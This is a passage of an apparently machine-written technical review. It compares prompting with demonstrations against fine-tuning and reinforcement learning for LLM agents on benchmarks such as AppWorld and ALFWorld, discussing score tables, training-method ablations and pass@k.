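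For prompting, Ferraz and colleagues retrieved the expert trajectories most relevant to each task. For training, they used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Agent | ALFWorld tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without examples | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with retrieved trajectories | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 94.1 |
| The scripted expert | 89.6 |

Prompting raised the model's score by 53.7 points, and fine-tuning raised it by 64.2. The difference of 10.5 points is about 14 of the 134 test tasks, or nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fine-tuned model also outscored the expert it imitated, perhaps because Ferraz and colleagues trained it only on the expert's successes.

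The retrieved examples included some of the expert's failures, which may have put prompting at a disadvantage. The test also suits fine-tuning because its tasks belong to the same six types as the training tasks, and Ferraz and colleagues warn that fine-tuned agents often do worse on new kinds of tasks. For familiar tasks, the result is still good evidence that training can work better than prompting with nearly the same data.

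Ferraz and colleagues also collected other groups' published results for Qwen2.5-7B on this test. Five prompting systems that store memories of past attempts scored between 33.6% and 42.7%. Seven trained agents scored between 66.4% and 85.1%. Ferraz and colleagues' prompted agent scored 83.6%, higher than five of the seven. The setups differ, so the exact ranking means little. But scores vary so much within each approach that a comparison between one prompted agent and one trained agent may depend mostly on how well each group built its agent.

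An experiment on medical questions had the opposite result. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, had Qwen3-32B write out step-by-step solutions to medical questions. They then used the solutions to improve a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, either by fine-tuning it or by putting five solutions in its prompt. Another language model graded the answers:

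| Question set | No examples | Fine-tuned | Five solutions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions (CareQA) | 22.9 | 22.0 | 24.4 |
| Questions on research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 65.6 | 65.6 | 70.8 |
| Severity of older patients' conditions (CECMed) | 39.0 | 40.8 | 64.2 |

On the severity task, including solutions in the prompt raised correctness by 25.2 points, while fine-tuning raised it by only 1.8. The reasoning in the solutions mattered, since correctness was 43.6% when the prompt gave five questions with answers but no reasoning.

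However, Zhu and colleagues chose high-scoring solutions for the prompt and a random sample for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model learned to imitate weaker reasoning as well as good, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of worse data. Each question also needs only one answer, with no environment to act in. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents, though it does show that fine-tuning can fail to help, as it did when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on AppWorld's reference solutions.

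### Better instructions against reinforcement learning

Neither of these experiments involved reinforcement learning. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared it with prompting on one model, Qwen3-8B. Their method, also called GEPA, improves the written instructions in a prompt and does not add demonstrations. It starts with a simple prompt and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool of candidates. Each candidate in the running has the best score on at least one validation example, and those that lead on more examples have a higher chance of selection.
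2. The model attempts a few training tasks with this prompt. GEPA records its reasoning, its tool calls, its scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.
4. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, it joins the pool, and GEPA tests it on the validation examples.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the final prompts with a model they had trained with GRPO using 24,000 rollouts per task. They also tested MIPROv2, an older method that chooses both instructions and examples for the prompt.

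| Task | Qwen3-8B at the start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
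| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and by about 6 points on average. It used an average of 3,936 rollouts per task, about a sixth as many as GRPO. The saving is larger if we count only the rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt. On IFBench, where this saving was greatest, it needed 678, about a thirty-fifth of GRPO's 24,000.

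The tasks resemble an agent's work much less than AppWorld does. The closest are HotpotQA and HoVer, where the model has to search for documents and use what it finds. Even there, a program determines the sequence of steps, and the model fills in parts such as the next search query. None of the six tasks requires dozens of actions in an environment that changes as the agent acts.

Those two search tasks also account for nearly all of GEPA's lead. It beat GRPO by 19.0 points on HotpotQA and 13.7 on HoVer, but by an average of only 0.7 on the other four tasks. A prompt that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 mini on HotpotQA suggests why instructions help so much with searching. It tells the model to look for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. For instance, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should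 search for the region. A few sentences can convey this strategy, while GRPO would have to find it by trial and error.

GEPA also had more information to learn from. GRPO gets only a score for each rollout, while GEPA can also use written feedback about what went wrong. Agrawal and colleagues see this as a main strength of the approach, but it means that GEPA's lead doesn't come only from changing the prompt instead of the weights.

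MIPROv2 is closer to what Gupta and colleagues did, because it puts worked examples in the prompt. It averaged 1.1 points less than GRPO, scoring much higher than GRPO on the two search tasks but well below the untrained model on AIME. On GPT-4.1 mini, MIPROv2 averaged 57.1 with instructions alone and 58.7 with examples added, while GEPA reached 65.2 without examples. GEPA's success is therefore a good reason to work on an agent's instructions, but it doesn't show that demonstrations can beat reinforcement learning.

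### One model on AppWorld

Two papers allow a rough comparison on AppWorld. Both started with Qwen3-14B and used the 90 tasks of the train split. Pu and colleagues trained the model with CANOPY, their version of reinforcement learning. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, kept the weights fixed and added a memory system called ReMe.

ReMe stores short lessons instead of whole trajectories. The model attempts each practice task eight times, compares its successes and failures, and writes lessons from them, with a note on when each applies. For a new task, ReMe retrieves the most relevant lessons and rewrites them as advice. One version keeps the memory fixed after practice, while the other keeps adding lessons from new tasks and deletes those that rarely lead to success.

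| Qwen3-14B on Test-N | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMe, fixed memory | 22.6 | 25.4 | 2.8 |
| ReMe, growing memory | 22.6 | 34.3 | 11.7 |
| CANOPY, 50 turns | 22.8 | 79.5 | 56.7 |
| CANOPY, 100 turns | 32.4 | 83.2 | 50.8 |

(Pu and colleagues list ReMe's score with Qwen3-14B as 42.0. In Cao and colleagues' own results, that score belongs to the larger Qwen3-32B.)

The two groups ran their agents with different software, but the untrained model scored almost the same in both, at 22.6 and 22.8. Both papers also average four attempts at each task. Differences in setup are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between ReMe and CANOPY with 50 turns.

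The version of ReMe with a fixed memory is the fairer comparison with CANOPY, because both stop learning before the test. The version with a growing memory apparently learns from the test tasks as it works through them, which no trained agent in the comparison could do. Even with this advantage, its gain was about a fifth of CANOPY's.

Part of the difference comes from the amount of practice. ReMe built its first memory from 720 attempts, while CANOPY used 2,880 rollouts in each of 90 training steps, or about 259,000 in total. Reinforcement learning could turn that much practice into a better agent, but how much ReMe would have improved with more attempts is unknown.

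ReMe may also be a poor stand-in for selected demonstrations. In Ferraz and colleagues' collection of ALFWorld results, whole trajectories did about twice as well as the memory systems. On AppWorld, GPT-4o scored 30.7 points higher with two selected trajectories than with no example. The same gain would take Qwen3-14B from 22.8 to 53.5, which is 26 points below CANOPY. Unless demonstrations help Qwen3-14B much more than they helped GPT-4o, the best reinforcement learning method beats them on AppWorld by a wide margin.

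CANOPY is newer than LOOP, though, and its lead doesn't show how Qwen2.5-32B would have done with selected demonstrations. That depends on whether a smaller model can use them as well as GPT-4o can.

### Do smaller models make less of examples?

Very small models can have trouble using what is in their prompts. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a game of choosing among ten buttons with unknown payouts. They filled the prompt with a record of random earlier choices and repeated the last one up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when that button paid badly. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it settled too early on the best button it had tried.

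A model with this habit might copy a step from a demonstration whether or not it suited the new task. But these prompts contained records of play, not solved examples. Qwen2.5-32B is also much closer in size to the model that mostly avoided the problem. The ALFWorld results show that even a 7-billion-parameter model can gain more than 50 points from examples when the tasks are simple enough.

Cao and colleagues tested ReMe with three sizes of Qwen3 on AppWorld. With the growing memory, the gain in points increased with size:

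| Model | Without memory | With ReMe | Gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0 | 24.7 | 9.7 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.6 | 34.3 | 11.7 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.2 | 42.0 | 14.8 | 1.94 |

The last column allows for the models' different starting points by using odds, the number of tasks solved for every task failed. ReMe nearly doubled the odds for all three models. The larger models may have had an advantage, because each model wrote its own lessons and a better model presumably writes better ones. On BFCL-V3, a test of calling functions correctly, the largest model gained the least, at 1.6 points, against 4.8 for the smallest and 6.3 for the middle one. These results show no consistent sign that smaller models benefit less.

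Earlier results also support this. GPT-4o-mini gained almost as much from selected examples as GPT-4o did, and GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B both gained more than 20 points from Claude's trajectories.

If Qwen2.5-32B responds to demonstrations as GPT-4o did, we can estimate its missing score with selected demonstrations. These multiplied GPT-4o's odds of success by 1.88. The same factor would raise Qwen's score from 39.2 to about 55, and adding GPT-4o's 15.2-point gain instead would raise it to 54.4. LOOP would then beat selected demonstrations on Qwen by about 16 points, or by about 12 if we use the average of its three training runs. GPT-4o would beat Qwen by about 11 points if both had demonstrations.

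This estimate is rough because Qwen's starting score is uncertain by a few points and models respond differently to demonstrations. But it suggests that GPT-4o came close to the LOOP agent largely because it was a stronger model to begin with. With the same demonstrations, Qwen2.5-32B would probably have scored slightly below most of the agents that Chen and colleagues trained from it.

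## What do the results show about how training methods differ?

Only a comparison between agents with the same base model and setup can show what a training method contributes. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly meet this condition, since they share a base model and a fixed demonstration. Among them, token-level LOOP led GRPO by 13.3 points on Test-N. That lead doesn't depend on GPT-4o's scores, which can't explain why one training method works better than another.

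### Whose solutions the agent imitates

The largest gap in scores among these agents is between methods that minimise the same kind of loss. Supervised fine-tuning on AppWorld's reference solutions (SFT-GT) lowered the base model's Test-N score from 39.2 to 6.2, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) raised it to 47.9 and expert iteration to 58.3. All three methods train the model to imitate successful solutions, so the difference comes from which solutions they use.

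The reference programs assume facts that an agent has to look up, and their observations contain no results. During training, the agent's score first fell on every split, including the training tasks. The training score then recovered to nearly 100%, but the dev and test scores stayed low. Chen and colleagues describe a switch from solving tasks through interaction to memorising the steps. Partway through, the agent tried to apply partly memorised solutions and did not find out the information it was missing.

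The score of 6.2 may exaggerate the damage, because it comes from a checkpoint taken after the training score had recovered. A checkpoint from the start of training would presumably have scored closer to the base model's 39.2. But no checkpoint seems to have scored higher than the base model on new tasks.

A smaller experiment found a milder version of the same problem. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 HotpotQA questions, once with GRPO and once by imitation of expert searches. They built these searches from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs contain the answer. They then gave the base model and both trained models 64 attempts at each of 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. The model trained by imitation solved 73 of the questions at least once, compared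 with 77 for the base model and 81 for the GRPO model.

The GRPO model alone solved nine questions and the imitating model alone solved one, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The imitating model also tried fewer approaches, averaging 14.7 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 45.5 for the GRPO model. Imitating ready-made solutions can therefore make an agent less flexible, even when the solutions contain real observations.

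### Which gaps survive repeated training?

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with expert iteration, DPO-MCTS, DMPO, RLOO and the two versions of GRPO scored between 57.0 and 59.0 on Test-N. Repeated evaluations of a single checkpoint varied by about as much, so these differences are not evidence that one method is better than another. Expert iteration did as well as methods that learn from failed rollouts, even though it discards all of them.

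The six differ more on Test-C, where the GRPO agents scored 39.5 and 42.7 and expert iteration scored 32.8. Chen and colleagues also found that expert iteration overfitted more to the training tasks. However, RLOO averaged 31.9 on Test-C over three training runs, so reinforcement learning did not always do better than expert iteration.

PPO and DPO-MCTS also had less favourable conditions. PPO used LOOP's basic settings, although Chen and colleagues say PPO needs more tuning. DPO-MCTS learned only from stored pairs because tree search took too much computation to repeat during training. Their scores are therefore weak evidence against critics and tree search.

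In mathematics, a more even comparison found almost no difference between algorithms. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran six of them in the same software, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. It compared each trained model's average score with the share of problems that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. All six fell short of that share by between 42.6 and 43.9 points. A mathematics problem needs only one answer, so the result may not carry over to agents, but it suggests that PPO's low score on AppWorld is not typical.

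LOOP's lead is the main difference left to explain. The table compares token-level LOOP with the six other agents that Chen and colleagues trained three times each. The standard errors are for the gaps between the three-run averages and were calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Agent | Difference from token-level LOOP | Gap, best runs | Gap, three-run averages | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
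| LOOP (trajectory) | one ratio per rollout | 18.0 | 17.5 | 5.2 |
| RLOO | one update per batch | 14.1 | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| GRPO | one update per batch, normalised rewards, KL penalty | 13.3 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | one update per batch, normalised rewards | 12.3 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| LOOP with normalised rewards | normalised rewards | 9.4 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| LOOP (turn) | one ratio per turn | 7.2 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

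With only three runs per method, a gap has to be at least about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. LOOP's leads over RLOO and its own trajectory version are large enough, but its lead over GRPO is slightly too small. Its leads over the turn version and the version with normalised rewards could easily be due to chance, although LOOP also leads both on Test-C.

LOOP's lead over RLOO supports making several updates from each batch of rollouts. But RLOO used LOOP's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and made only one update per batch, while LOOP made up to eight. RLOO may therefore have learned less from the same rollouts, and a higher learning rate might have closed part of the gap.

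The case against normalising rewards is weaker than the 9.4-point gap suggests. Chen and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Yet without its KL penalty, GRPO, which does this division, averaged 3.9 points more than RLOO, which doesn't, and scored 7.4 points more on Test-C. The two agents also weight long rollouts differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation. But it shows no sign that normalisation does harm when each batch is used for only one update.

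### What LOOP changed in the agent's behaviour

Chen and colleagues counted several habits in the rollouts of the base model and the LOOP agent, with three rollouts per task:

| Habit | Dev: base | Dev: LOOP | Train: base | Train: LOOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation lookups per rollout | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| "Assume", "assumed" or "assuming" per rollout | 0.68 | 0.024 | 1.94 | 1.54 |
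| "Dummy" per rollout | 0.18 | 0.029 | 0.20 | 0.037 |
| Failed API calls on which the agent gave up | 23% | 7.6% | 29% | 4.1% |
| Turns with several blocks of code | 8.0% | 1.3% | 11% | 5.3% |
| Execution errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Giving up on a call means that the agent never got the same function to work later in the rollout. The word "dummy" usually marked an invented value, such as a placeholder password.

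Most of the changes are similar on both sets of tasks, but the word count for assumptions fell about thirtyfold on the dev tasks and by only a fifth on the training tasks. A few rollouts that repeat the word many times could distort this count, so the thirtyfold drop probably overstates the change. Chen and colleagues did not test how much each habit contributed to the score.

An early attempt at the roommates task shows how these habits combine. The agent tried to log in to Venmo with a made-up password, even though it knew where to find the real one. In the same turn, it wrote code to fetch the real password, log in again and request the transactions, but none of that code ran because the first login failed. Later, its request to the phone app failed because it had no access token. Instead of logging in, it invented four email addresses for the roommates.

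After training with LOOP, the agent still varied how it solved a task. Chen and colleagues ran it 100 times on the same task, and it succeeded 98 times, with 94 different sequences of API calls. The sequences followed four broad strategies, such as searching the contacts first or starting from the Venmo feed. Chen and colleagues think this variety explains how training on only 72 tasks could help with new ones, because it lets the agent discover better solutions early on and keeps it from memorising one solution later.

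### Could a demonstration teach the same habits?

A demonstration can show these behaviours. A solved task that involves roommates shows the agent looking them up in the phone's contact book, and almost any solved task includes a login with a real password. Written guidelines like Gupta and colleagues' can also include direct instructions for some of these behaviours.

But untrained Qwen made these mistakes even with one fixed demonstration of a successful run in its prompt. A demonstration selected for the task would probably correct more of the mistaken assumptions, because it can show where to find the fact the task requires. It may help less with impatience, since the agent that guessed a password already knew how to get the right one.

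Agents given a relevant demonstration look up documentation less often, because the demonstration shows how a particular function works. Training Qwen with LOOP made it look up documentation more often, because it learned to check before using any function.

Recovering from errors is probably the hardest behaviour to demonstrate. A successful trajectory shows a recovery only if the agent that produced it made a mistake along the way, and the new agent may make a different one. Reinforcement learning lets an agent practise recovering from its own mistakes.

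Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that much of the benefit lies here. They compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO on two tasks where they could score individual steps: multi-turn programming and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. They put both versions in the same situation, sampled 16 actions from each and compared the actions' average quality.

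| Share of situations where the trained model acted better | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Just after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |

Training did not improve the next action in ordinary situations, and may have made it slightly worse. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately inserted a mistake, the trained model did better in about two thirds of cases. It also went on to succeed more often (38.5% against 22.9% on programming, and 51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake). Its advantage was larger later in a run and smaller when they allowed fewer turns.

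These tasks are much simpler than AppWorld, but the finding fits the fall in LOOP's give-up rate. It also means that an agent trained this way needs enough turns to correct its mistakes, and that those mistakes must be reversible, which a wrong payment may not be.

### CANOPY and the problem of identical rewards

LOOP trains with six rollouts per task, while CANOPY, which Pu and colleagues used to train Qwen3-14B, samples 32. CANOPY rewards only complete successes, so a task's rollouts provide no training signal if they all fail or all succeed.

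Suppose that each of $n$ rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$. All of them succeed with probability $p^n$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The group is mixed in every other case, so

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a hard task with $p = 0.05$, the chance of a mixed group is 26.5% with six rollouts, 34% with eight and 81% with 32. If $p$ is small, $p^n$ is negligible, and the group size needed to reach a target chance $\tau$ is about

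$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $\tau = 0.8$ and $p = 0.05$, this gives 31.4.

Larger groups do not produce more successes for the same number of rollouts, though. Four groups of eight have the same 81% chance of at least one success as a single group of 32. But mixed groups are less likely to depend on a single success when they are larger: 83% have only one success with eight rollouts, compared with 40% with 32. In a group of eight with one success, GRPO's normalisation gives that rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, against $-0.38$ for each failure, so one lucky attempt determines almost the whole update.

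The rest of CANOPY is meant to keep the agent from narrowing its behaviour as it practises the same 90 tasks repeatedly. It makes one update per batch and applies a small KL penalty for moving away from the base model. It also weights every token the agent wrote equally, so that long rollouts count fully. It limits how much the agent writes in a whole rollout, but sets no separate limit for each turn.

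Pu and colleagues then retrained the agent six times, changing one part of the method each time. The last column shows entropy, which measures how evenly the trained agent spreads probability over possible next tokens.

| Change to CANOPY | Test-N TGC | Loss | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | | 0.217 |
| Partial reward for each test passed | 77.7 | 1.8 | 0.194 |
| Averaging within each rollout first | 74.1 | 5.4 | 0.140 |
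| Leaving out the hardest tasks | 73.5 | 6.0 | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5 | 7.0 | 0.038 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1 | 16.4 | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | 17.4 | 0.036 |

Each variant had only one training run. If CANOPY's runs vary as much as LOOP's, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the difference between two runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The four smaller losses could then be due to chance, and only the last two would stand out. ProCredit's runs varied much less, so the middle three losses may still be real.

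The two large losses also have more than one possible cause. The agent trained with groups of eight used a quarter as many rollouts in total, and Pu and colleagues call a test with equal totals the most important open check on their central claim. Making two updates per batch doubled the number of updates and halved the number of rollouts used for each. Outdated rollouts are not an obvious cause, because clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens.

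*Where to Start, How to Move* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tests a different remedy for groups of rollouts that all fail, and its results give some idea of how much those groups matter. The method replays the first steps of a known solution and lets the agent finish the task. The starting point moves earlier when at least 12 of 16 rollouts succeed and later when at most one succeeds. On AppWorld, Qwen3-8B scored 43.1 on Test-N after ordinary GRPO and 47.2 with these guided starts. On Test-C, the scores were 20.9 and 22.3. Both scores rose as expected, but the gains are small and come from single training runs.

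### Why LOOP and CANOPY give opposite advice

Chen and colleagues' results favour making several updates per batch, dropping the KL penalty and leaving out the hardest tasks, but CANOPY lost points with each of these changes.

Pu and colleagues attribute the disagreement over hard tasks to group size. In their view, small groups rarely contain a success on a hard task, and when one does, that lone success has too much influence. This account fits GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward better than it fits LOOP. With LOOP's partial rewards, even a group of failures can provide a signal, and a lone success in a group of six gets an advantage of at most 1. If the hardest tasks hurt LOOP, partial rewards for the wrong approach are a more likely reason. Pu and colleagues also raise this possibility, but partial rewards lowered CANOPY's score by only 1.8 points.

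The number of attempts per task may explain the disagreement over the KL penalty. CANOPY's agent attempted each training task 2,880 times, while LOOP's best run allowed about 300 attempts per task. CANOPY's agents improved almost identically with and without the penalty for the first half of training. After about step 70 of 90, the agent without the penalty lost most of its variety and stopped improving on the dev tasks. Chen and colleagues' GRPO agents may have made too few attempts to reach that point.

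The results on reusing rollouts are harder to reconcile. Several updates per batch helped LOOP, or at least did not hurt it, while two updates per batch lowered CANOPY's score by 17.4 points. The experiments differ in base model, reward, group size and learning rate, any of which could matter, so each result is evidence only about reusing rollouts within that method.

Software faults can affect results more than any of these choices. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld server was corrupting some rollouts, which training treated as the agent's failures, and runs stalled at a TGC of about 47. After they stabilised the server, comparable runs reached 73 to 74. That gain of about 26 points is larger than the effect of any component they tested. The comparison between LOOP's 71.3 and CANOPY's 79.5 is also uncertain, because the two groups used different server software.

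### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

An agent's score can rise because it solves new tasks or because it solves more reliably the ones it could already sometimes solve. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, its chance of passing is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

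Suppose a base model solves task A 50% of the time and task B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each task, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only task A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have produced them. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions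 it already had. They add that one reason may be that the training doesn't have the model interact with an environment over several turns.

Pu and colleagues claim that CANOPY goes further. In its leaderboard run, their trained agent solved 86.9% of Test-N tasks with one attempt at each, while the base model, under the same limits, solved 58.9% at least once in four attempts. On Test-C, the figures were 67.6% and 37.7%. Training therefore helped more than giving the base model four attempts.

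But four attempts are too few to find the limit of what the base model can do, and Yue and colleagues used 128 or more. On AppWorld's training tasks, Chen and colleagues' untrained Qwen2.5-32B solved 87 of 90 when it could keep trying for hours. The model and tasks are different, but the result shows how far repeated attempts can raise a score.

With the larger limits, CANOPY's lead over the base model in average score on Test-N falls from 50.8 points with one attempt to 34.6 with four. On Test-C, it barely changes, from 46.4 to 44.8. This suggests that the base model may catch up on many of the normal tasks with more attempts, but there is little sign of this on the harder ones.

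Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, used a stricter test. They increased the number of attempts until doubling it no longer helped the base model. On training tasks from four environments, including AppWorld, ordinary GRPO did not get past this ceiling. On AppWorld, though, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on unseen easy tasks only from 47.8 to 49.3, so its failure to pass the ceiling there is weak evidence about what better training runs could achieve.

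Szot and colleagues' method, strategy-guided exploration, did get past it. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy, sampled at a higher temperature than the action, so that attempts differ in what they try to do and not only in the details. During training, the model is also sometimes given a failed strategy and has to propose another. In a note-taking app, for example, the agent had to change a file's extension from a menu. With ordinary sampling, it tapped slightly different points on the current extension, while with the new method it also tried the menu.

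On programming problems, the agent trained with strategies solved 73% in a single attempt, while the base model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. On AppWorld, the trained agent solved fewer tasks in a single attempt than the base model did in many, but it solved more when both had many attempts. It also scored 66.6 on the unseen tasks. These results are better evidence of new ability than CANOPY's result, and they suggest that GRPO's limit comes partly from how it explores.

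Zhai and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. On the 100 questions with dependent searches, the GRPO model solved five that the base model never solved in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model solved. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Also, a model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the base model might have solved some of the five with more attempts.

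Results from long tasks suggest that the two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues found that trained models kept outperforming their base models on four interactive benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. Yet on a benchmark of command-line tasks, the base model assigned almost as much probability to the trained model's individual actions as to its own, although complete successful runs were much more likely under the trained model.

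Small improvements at each step can have this effect. Suppose an agent can already perform every step of a task but makes an acceptable choice only 80% of the time. If the task needs 40 acceptable choices in a row, the agent succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 45% of the time.

Whether that is a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. When a user asks an agent to pay a friend, the first attempt is the one that matters, because there are no unit tests to identify a successful attempt and the agent can't safely repeat the payment 64 times.

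## How do the two compare with 2026 models and on other tasks?

By 2026, both kinds of agent scored far higher on AppWorld than in the 2025 comparison, and the best of each again had similar scores. In *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 83.9% of Test-N as a plain ReAct agent and 89.3% with ASSAY, the paper's method for choosing which written lessons to put in the prompt. Pu and colleagues' Qwen3-14B, trained with CANOPY, solved 86.9% in the run they submitted to AppWorld's public leaderboard and averaged 83.2% over four runs.

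GPT-4o needed selected demonstrations to come near the best trained agent of 2025. Sonnet 4.5 matched CANOPY's average without any lessons. Its plain score is also about 33 points above GPT-4o's score with a fixed demonstration, while selected demonstrations had added only 15 points for GPT-4o. Most of the prompted side's progress therefore seems to come from better models. ("Plain" means that the prompt has no added lessons. It may still contain AppWorld's fixed demonstration.)

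| Agent | Model | Test-N TGC | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCL-GP (reusable programs) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2 | three variants solved together, with feedback from the tests |
| ASSAY (written lessons) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.3 | apparently one run |
| ASSAY | GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | apparently one run |
| CANOPY (reinforcement learning) | Qwen3-14B | 86.9 | one leaderboard run |
| Plain agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9 | apparently one run |
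| Plain agent | GPT-5.4 | 82.1 | apparently one run |
| ACE (written lessons and examples) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.2 | apparently one run |
| ESAT (supervised fine-tuning) | Qwen3-14B | 75.2 | average of eight runs |
| LOOP (reinforcement learning) | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | one leaderboard run |
| Selected demonstrations | GPT-4o | 68.5 | one leaderboard run |

The table probably understates what prompted agents can now do. Newer models have replaced both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026, and Wang and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning.

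ESAT is unusual among the trained agents because it was trained without running AppWorld. It learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions to generated tasks, with simulated API responses. It still scored higher than LOOP, but it also started from a newer base model.

GPT-4o was also slightly closer to LOOP in the leaderboard runs than in the published averages, seven tasks behind instead of nine. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, a dataset made from the leaderboard's files, gives pass rates of 47.4% for GPT-4o and 54.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. These match the two agents' leaderboard scores when both test sets are pooled. The lab has released the results for individual tasks, so researchers could measure how often the two agents succeed on the same tasks and calculate a proper paired standard error.

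### Why the table is not a ranking

Each score measures a model together with its harness, the software that builds the model's prompt, runs its actions and sets its limits. On *AppWorld Normal*, the same version of GPT-4o has four entries, ranging from 32.1 to 48.8. *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) lists AppWorld scores between 61 and 70 for Claude Opus 4.5 in five harnesses. Those scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 tasks, so chance may explain part of the spread.

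The comparison also depends on the number of runs. CANOPY scores three points above plain Sonnet 4.5 in its leaderboard run, but slightly below it when averaged over four runs. ASSAY beats the leaderboard run by only 2.4 points, or four tasks. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, even before accounting for the grouping of tasks in threes.

HCL-GP's 98.2 comes from a different kind of test. Sohrabi and colleagues' system receives all three variants of a scenario at once and writes a single program that takes the details as inputs. For payment requests to Stacy, Omar and Lena, the inputs might be a person and an amount. The system runs the program on all three tasks and checks the results against AppWorld's correct outcomes. If any task fails, the system receives the errors and can revise the program up to three times.

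An ordinary agent sees one variant at a time and does not find out whether it passed, so HCL-GP can correct mistakes that would count as failures for every other agent in the table. Its TGC and SGC are both 98.2, which corresponds to 55 of the 56 scenarios. This is good evidence that a model can write reusable programs when it has a reliable checker, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed on a user's first request.

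Published comparisons also mix up the measures. Pu and colleagues list 75.3 and 70.3 as Sonnet 4.5's SGC on Test-N with and without ASSAY, but Wang and colleagues report these as TGC scores on Test-C. Wang and colleagues do report an "SGC" of 94.0 for plain Sonnet 4.5, but they define it as partial credit for sub-goals. This score is higher than the model's TGC, which is impossible for scenario goal completion because that requires solving all three variants of a scenario. It is therefore unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 is as consistent across variants as CANOPY, whose SGC was 80.4.

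### Worked examples and written lessons

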